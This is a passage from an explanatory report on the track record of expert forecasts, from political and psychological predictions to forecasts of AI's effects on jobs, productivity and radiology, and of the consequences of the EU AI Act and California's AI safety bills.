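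These lessons are useful, but they do not identify a reliable group of experts. Methods and team characteristics explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, far less than the differences between measures did. Only one of the top teams in the first tournament won anything in the second.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change from 2018 to 2020 and beyond* (2022) forecast American opinion on 60 questions, using a theory about which moral arguments persuade people. The forecasts beat the study's simple benchmark but were no more accurate than extending past trends.

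None of these studies tested conditional forecasts. A scientist might be unable to predict next year's level of life satisfaction, yet correctly predict how much a new law will raise or lower it. But anyone who promises a particular outcome after a reform, such as a city without slums, also has to forecast everything else that will affect that outcome.

### Getting the direction right

Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, set an easier test. In April and May 2020 they asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, whether various things in American society would increase or decrease over six months and over a year. A coin toss would be right half the time. The scientists were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the first six months and 35.1 per cent about the full year. A sample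 of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well, and scientists who called themselves experts on a topic did no better.

Accuracy varied widely between questions. After six months, 89 per cent of the scientists had correctly predicted that depression would rise, but only 13 per cent were right about life satisfaction, which most had expected to fall. At one year, only 9 per cent were right about depression. Because most scientists shared the same expectations, the averages depend heavily on which questions could be checked, and there were ten of these at six months but only five at one year. The result of 35.1 per cent is therefore poor evidence that scientists are generally less accurate than a coin toss, though it does show that hundreds of them can make the same mistake.

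In the autumn Hutcherson and colleagues asked another 270 scientists what had already happened over the previous six months. The scientists were right 51.9 per cent of the time, so they had trouble judging the recent past as well as the future. Good figures for most of these subjects were not yet available, and the scientists probably relied on the same impressions as everybody else. The Earl of Lichfield made a similar mistake about the penny post when he misjudged how many letters people were already sending.

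Psychologists seldom gave the public much basis for judging their statements. Of 719 remarks they made in the press early in the pandemic, 27 per cent were outside the speaker's field. Nearly half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications cited research. Yet in a later survey, Americans expected psychologists to predict social change more accurately than most other kinds of scientist.

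### Political experts and experiments

Studies of forecasts made in more ordinary years, before the pandemic, found similar weaknesses. From the 1980s to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them, for example, how likely it was that a government would fall or a country's growth would speed up. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that their forecasts were less accurate than simple statistical extrapolation. Specialists were hardly better on their own subjects than well-informed people from other fields.

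Because the experts gave probabilities, Tetlock could measure their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Tetlock's experts were overconfident. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible took place, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

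Experts' political views and professional rank made little difference to their accuracy. Those who combined many ideas and readily admitted mistakes were more accurate than those who explained everything by one large theory. Macaulay and Marx each relied on one large theory when they forecast what working-class voters would do, but some of the good forecasts about the seven reforms also came from people with a single idea.

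Experts do better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid thousands of online workers to press two keys in turn for ten minutes, and offered different groups different rewards or encouragement. They then told 208 academic experts how a few of the groups had performed and asked them to predict the rest. The average forecast was fairly accurate, and it beat the forecasts of 96 per cent of the experts. Senior and much-cited academics did no better than the others. The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual numbers than those of students and online workers, but were no better at ranking the groups by productivity.

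Two other studies had similar results. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), researchers' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the experiment's effects, compared with 0.38 for participants recruited at a university (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics in social psychological research* (2018) describes a study in which volunteers predicted two political effects in psychologists' writing. On average, they got the direction of both right but overestimated their size, forecasting 0.41 and 0.45 on a standard scale when the results were 0.21 and 0.33.

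Experiments are easier to forecast partly because the researcher decides exactly what each group receives, and a comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. The key-pressing experiment was also over in minutes. A legislature may amend a reform before and after passing it, and the full effects may take decades to appear, so experts' success with experiments is only a modest reason to trust them on reforms. The accuracy of the average forecast is more useful to governments, which would usually do better by averaging independent estimates from several experts than by relying on the most eminent one.

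### Forecasts for the year 2000

Very few people have made long-range forecasts that are clear enough to score. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener are an exception. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations, and in 2002 a researcher named Albright asked eight technical experts to judge which had happened. Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed the results for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. The panel judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. The best included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included months of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

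Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that each innovation had a responsible advocate who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. This may mean only that they thought most of the items fairly likely. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and said they would bet on these at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. The 100 main forecasts were supposed to be likelier than these 25, so Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

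It is harder to say whether 45 per cent was a poor result in itself. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no score to compare it with. A list of safe predictions would have scored higher but been less informative. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were also too vague for the judges to agree on.

The list is weaker evidence about forecasts of social consequences, because nearly all of it concerns what engineers would be able to make and whether people would use it. Somebody who correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers could still be wrong about which jobs would disappear and who would gain. If a forecaster has a 45 per cent chance of being right that an invention will arrive, and then an even chance of being right about its effects on society, the chance of getting both right is less than one in four.

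## Predictions about AI's effects on society and about AI laws

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge both what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. Since 2022 experts have often underestimated what AI can do, and they have only a short record of predicting how people will use it. Two famous warnings about jobs from the 2010s have not come true as most people remember them, though one was never a forecast of job losses. Newer warnings cover the years to 2030 and beyond, and the job figures for 2026 fit several explanations. AI laws should be easier to judge because they resemble past reforms, but politicians have vetoed, weakened or moved to postpone much of what the forecasts covered.

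### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk from computers, a figure journalists have repeated ever since. They asked machine learning experts to read descriptions of the tasks in 70 occupations and judge whether existing technology could do them, given enough data. An algorithm then used these judgements to estimate the probability that each of 632 other occupations could be automated. The 47 per cent is the share of jobs in occupations with a probability of 70 per cent or more.

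Osborne and Frey had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but many readers took their result as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), they repeated that sentence and added that their study "wasn't even a prediction". *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn’t Happen* (2022), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called the forecast dystopian and answered that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013.

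Their defence is mostly fair, but their 2018 statement that they had given no timeline was incomplete. According to slides from Technequality, a European research project, the original paper said the jobs might be automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". That is vague, but it is shorter than the period in their 2018 comparison with farming, which employed over 40 per cent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 per cent. If the 47 per cent prediction could take a century to come true, job figures from a single decade could not count against it.

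They also claimed one success. Their experts had judged that machines could not replace waiters, but the algorithm estimated that they could, and a restaurant chain called Eatsa then opened without waiters. The chain showed that this was technically possible, and the estimate covered only technical possibility. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019, and waiting tables is still one of the most common jobs in America.

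Other researchers used the same expert judgements and got much lower figures. A team at Mannheim estimated 9 per cent and the OECD 14 per cent, partly because they allowed for differences in what workers in the same occupation did. Osborne and Frey objected that the Mannheim method treated sex and education as protection, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This is a good objection to the 9 per cent figure, but it does not apply to the OECD's. A range this wide from one set of 70 judgements suggests that the headline number depends heavily on the method.

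A better test is whether jobs scored as risky have done worse than jobs scored as safe. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked this for 70 occupations in *Rethinking Automation Risk*.

| Risk score from Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in jobs, 2019–24 | Average change in wages, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70 per cent or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30 to 70 per cent) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
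| Low (under 30 per cent) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The safe jobs did best, as the scores implied. The high-risk average is misleading, though, because it counts every occupation equally, however few people work in it. The number of fashion models rose by 131 per cent, and without them the high-risk group would have lost about 6 per cent of its jobs. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and the number of switchboard operators by 47 per cent. But these 70 occupations were not randomly selected from the original 702, and the pandemic came in the middle of the period.

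The scores were less accurate about which work would be hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had expected jobs that need creative and social skills to be difficult for computers, so they gave writers a 4 per cent chance of automation, mathematicians 5 per cent and roofers 90 per cent. But language models could write and do mathematics before robots could mend roofs. Even so, the occupations in which people can make most use of these models gained 4 per cent more jobs between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues. The public forecast of mass job losses had therefore not come true for either kind of work by 2024.

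### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose pioneering work on deep learning helped to create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but then added, according to a fuller quotation in Inside Story, "It might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

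Ten years later, radiologists are doing very well. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* reports that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent in a decade. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

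Gans separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice, and the prediction was the better of the two. Five years was too short, but ten was not absurd. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, software that sorted the scans by risk cut the number of readings by 44 per cent without missing more cancers. The advice also required Hinton to know how many scans doctors would order, what else radiologists do all day, and how hospitals would use the software. He was no better placed to judge these things than the Postmaster General was to judge how many letters people would write if postage cost a penny.

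How many radiologists a hospital needs depends on the number of scans as well as the speed of reading them. Suppose ten radiologists each read 50 scans a day, and new software raises this to 75. Seven of them could now do the same work. But if doctors order 50% more scans because the service is quicker, the hospital still needs all ten. The radiologists who spoke to CNN said rising demand for scans and an ageing population were likely reasons their work had grown.

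In other places AI has reduced the number of radiologists. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 health-check centres and reads seven or eight million images a year. iKang had AI read each image first and then employed fewer radiologists. This approach probably suits routine screening of mostly healthy people better than hospital work, because the cases are more alike. A single forecast for the whole profession could not account for such differences.

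If hospitals had taken the advice and stopped accepting radiology trainees in 2016, they would have been short of radiologists from about 2021, because radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school.

### Rival forecasts of growth

Current forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ so much that at most a few can be right. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists published estimates ranging from a marginal effect on output to "explosive" growth that keeps accelerating.

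In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He started from research suggesting that AI could help with tasks making up about 20 per cent of American work, measured by wages. He assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks, or 4.6 per cent of all work. In early experiments AI had cut the labour cost of a task by about 27 per cent, or 14.4 per cent of the total cost including machinery and other capital. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year.

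His arithmetic is sound, but he assumed that AI's abilities would stay about the same as when he wrote. If AI could help with half of all work, and firms used it for half of that, the same method would give 3.6 per cent over the decade, more than five times his estimate. Other economists have made less cautious assumptions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. It also cites a model by Anton Korinek in which machines can do nearly all human work, productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

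Official productivity figures can rule out very little of this so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of output per hour fell by more than 1 per cent in 2022 and rose by more than 2 per cent in 2024. An extra 0.07 points would be undetectable in a series that varies this much. A lasting extra point a year would take several years to distinguish from an ordinary upswing, and economists would still have to show that AI caused it.

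### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. He claimed only that this could happen, but he gave a quantity and a date, which most such warnings lack. The warning both helps and harms his interests, because it promotes his product as powerful but also encourages governments to regulate it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said similar things. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), both men think that demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances.

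Most professional forecasters and economists expect much less. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting studies. The typical member of each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, slightly faster than the 2 per cent in standard medium-term projections. The median economist expected 58.3 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 per cent, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Ageing accounts for part of that fall. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines the estimates of an online forecasting community, projects that American employment will be 1 per cent higher in 2027 and 4 per cent lower in 2035.

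The economists made these modest forecasts even though they gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Asked to assume this case, the economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent, with 55 per cent of adults in the labour force by 2050. About half of the fall in participation, or ten million jobs, would be due to AI.

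Karger and colleagues used these conditional forecasts to find out why the experts disagreed. If one economist expects growth of 2 per cent and another expects 5 per cent only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, their forecasts should converge when both assume rapid progress. In the survey, the range of forecasts widened under that assumption. Most of the disagreement about the long run was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, so much of it would remain even if the experts knew exactly what future AI systems would be like.

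The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found and which took part in that survey, also questions a regular panel of experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, 53 per cent of the experts thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040, up from 38 per cent nine months earlier. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's summer forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, the median expert expected rich countries to be growing by 5 per cent a year in 2050 and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 per cent or more. The forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria was 500,000 a year with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Yet the experts expected people's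 satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 out of 10, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Many gave the stability of the past trend as their reason. Relying on the trend is sensible, because social scientists have rarely forecast more accurately than a simple trend, but a trend from years without rapid AI progress is weaker evidence about a world with it.

### Missing jobs

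In November 2026 a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

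RAISE US, which aims to help workers adapt to AI, has partners that include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). These partnerships are no reason to doubt the job counts. The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom might explain part of the gap.

The shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs assumes that the 2005 to 2019 growth trend would have continued, which would have produced 33.4 million jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million. If growth after 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year lower for reasons other than AI, such as slower growth in the working population, the shortfall is less than 400,000. The fall since April 2023 does not depend on this assumption, but its timing makes AI a less likely cause. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only five months earlier, and few companies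 could have reorganized around it so soon. The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates from almost zero to about 5 per cent in little more than a year.

Evidence about young workers is more consistent with an effect of AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed elsewhere. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September 2026, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and earned 13 per cent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. These losses are much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs that Amodei forecast, though the period his forecast covers has more than three years left.

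Researchers who try to isolate AI's effect have reached conflicting results. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two others, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to others, while pay in those occupations rose. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found weaker wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on the number of jobs. These findings could both be true, because Edlich and Slok looked at workers of all ages, and job losses among beginners may not show up in an average made up mostly of older workers. The two studies also measured exposure to AI differently.

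In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it should have cut back more than the others. The finding is evidence against AI as the main cause, but does not rule it out. A firm that has not adopted AI may still stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, or because a rival using AI has taken its customers.

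Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed in late November 2026 thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of the next recession. Most expected growth to continue, and the most common date they gave for that recession was 2029 or later. Many people could then lose their jobs because AI had disappointed investors, which neither Amodei nor Acemoglu was forecasting. The euro's sceptics had similarly expected a crisis but overlooked the surge in cheap lending that caused the worst one.

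### Abilities that arrived early

Forecasters of AI's abilities have mostly erred in one direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. It has since scored the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

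| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is a bad result, but the four misses are weaker evidence than they look. All four forecasts depended on how fast language models would improve, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong. The forecasters also overestimated some other technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less than it did. Software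 improved faster than they expected and heavy equipment improved more slowly, which may also help to explain why AI has affected writers before roofers.

Some later forecasts did better. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, reports that the average forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Those forecasts looked only a year ahead, which is easier.

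Experts have misjudged the pace of AI progress even when forecasting only months ahead. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, for a system to complete it 80 per cent of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on 8 May METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

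A social forecast based on AI's present abilities, like Acemoglu's, can therefore go out of date within a year or two. But this doesn't show that forecasts of social effects are also too low. Radiologists kept their jobs even after software could read scans, and the typical economist expects moderate changes even from machines that outperform people.

### The European AI Act

Forecasts about the effects of AI laws resemble the earlier ones about factories and car exhausts, because a law has a text, a date and a defined set of people who must obey it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its strictest rules, short of bans, were for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or approve loans. The Commission estimated that a company selling a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500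 to have it checked.

The Center for Data Innovation, an offshoot of ITIF, predicted a far larger burden, estimating that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the costs would fall only on high-risk systems, which the Commission put at 5 to 15 per cent of the total, and that many firms already did some of what the Act required. The second point concerns what would happen without the law, and misjudging this was also the most common source of error in the American environmental estimates.

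Companies made threats as well as estimates. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He objected to a draft that might have classed systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The final Act gave general-purpose models separate and mostly lighter rules, and OpenAI stayed. As in the doctors' dispute with Aneurin Bevan, nobody can know whether OpenAI would have carried out its threat.

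The benefits that supporters promised are also hard to find. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, called the Act a "launchpad" for European start-ups. In November 2025 the Commission, citing competitiveness, proposed to simplify the Act. It also proposed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Officials had been too optimistic about the timetable, as the planners of Britain's smokeless zones were. Nobody has yet been able to measure what the rules cost over a normal year, so the Commission's estimate of €6,000 and the centre's estimate of €31 billion remain untested.

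Some products reached Europe late, for varying reasons. Apple held back its AI features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a model the same year and complained of uncertainty over data protection. Critics can fairly say that European regulation as a whole delayed these products, but the delays are not evidence of the AI Act's effects.

### Two California bills

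In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said it would harm universities and small companies. Hinton supported it, and Amodei wrote, after some amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

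Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody can score these forecasts. His veto message included his own forecast that smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best on several tests. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model whose final training run, the company said, cost under $6 million. This supports Newsom's doubt about using cost to judge danger, although a model that does well at mathematics is not necessarily dangerous.

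Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, or face fines of up to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups warned that each state would write different rules. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, but its governor had it rewritten to follow California's more closely, so the warning has only partly come true.

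The big AI companies did not leave California. This doesn't show that people were wrong to predict that SB 1047 would drive companies away, because SB 53 dropped the new liability and the shutdown requirement that they had most disliked.

SB 53 probably costs little and may have changed little, since most of the companies it covers had already published safety plans voluntarily. One early effect is that outsiders can hold a company to its plan. In February 2026 a campaign group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its plan required, which OpenAI denied. It is much harder to judge whether the law makes a catastrophe less likely. Catastrophes as large as those it describes, with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, would be rare even without the law, so several years without one would be almost no evidence that it works.

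### Whether past reforms are a fair comparison

The record of past reforms is useful for AI only if the cases are alike in relevant ways. One difference is that no legislature enacted AI. Parliament freed the slaves on a set date, so historians can compare the years before and after, while AI spreads through the separate decisions of companies and about a billion users, and changes as it spreads. But this mostly makes AI's effects harder to measure. The Danish study was possible because firms adopt AI at different times, much as American states gave women the vote at different times. Several of the past reforms also coincided with other changes that contributed to their results. Natural gas cleared much of Britain's smoke, and cheap rail freight produced much of the cut in sulphur emissions that the American law was meant to achieve.

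A more serious difference is that AI changes faster than factories did. Parliament had about twenty years after the first effective Factory Act to find and close its gaps. A legislature that took as long to fix an AI law would be regulating systems that nobody used any more. SB 1047 used the cost of training to identify the most powerful models, and that test looked doubtful within months.

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", whose abilities can improve quickly while its use spreads slowly. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around them. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow adoption as one reason for their modest forecasts. People who expect faster change can reply that AI users need no new wiring. A tenth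 of the world's population had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its release, according to Broady and colleagues. That is very fast, but drafting an email with a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one. Which side is right will depend on whether AI agents can eventually do that reorganizing themselves.

The comparison with past reforms is weakest for irreversible harm. Americans repealed Prohibition after fourteen years, and the Treasury learned within months that its estimate for spectacles was wrong. If an AI system caused a disaster on the scale that Hinton fears, people might not get a second attempt. Past reforms cannot supply a base rate for such disasters, because a list of them would not include a society that had destroyed itself.

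Sceptics reasonably reply that the same argument would justify stopping almost anything. Opponents of wider suffrage also warned of the end of civilization. Irreversibility is a reason to take precautions even against a fairly unlikely danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right either, because in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, people's accuracy on the short-run questions was unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

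The old cases are most useful for showing how take-up, incentives and politics shape outcomes. These factors explain why hospitals kept their radiologists and iKang did not, and they are the ones that people who predicted plunder, ruin and massacre most often left out. A forecast of 20 per cent unemployment is incomplete unless it includes how voters and governments would respond as unemployment rose. Preparations have already begun. RAISE US started with more than $500 million for training and similar programmes. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72 per cent of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI and 14 per cent supported a guaranteed job for everyone.

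In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the strongest argument against relying on this. Governments have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. British rulers extended the vote when they feared unrest, and taxed the rich most heavily when they needed mass armies. If AI can do the work and the fighting, voters may lose much of the power that brought about these changes. They could still vote, unlike most of the freed slaves, mill children and working women in the earlier cases, but nobody knows how much influence voting would give them in a state that no longer depended on their labour.
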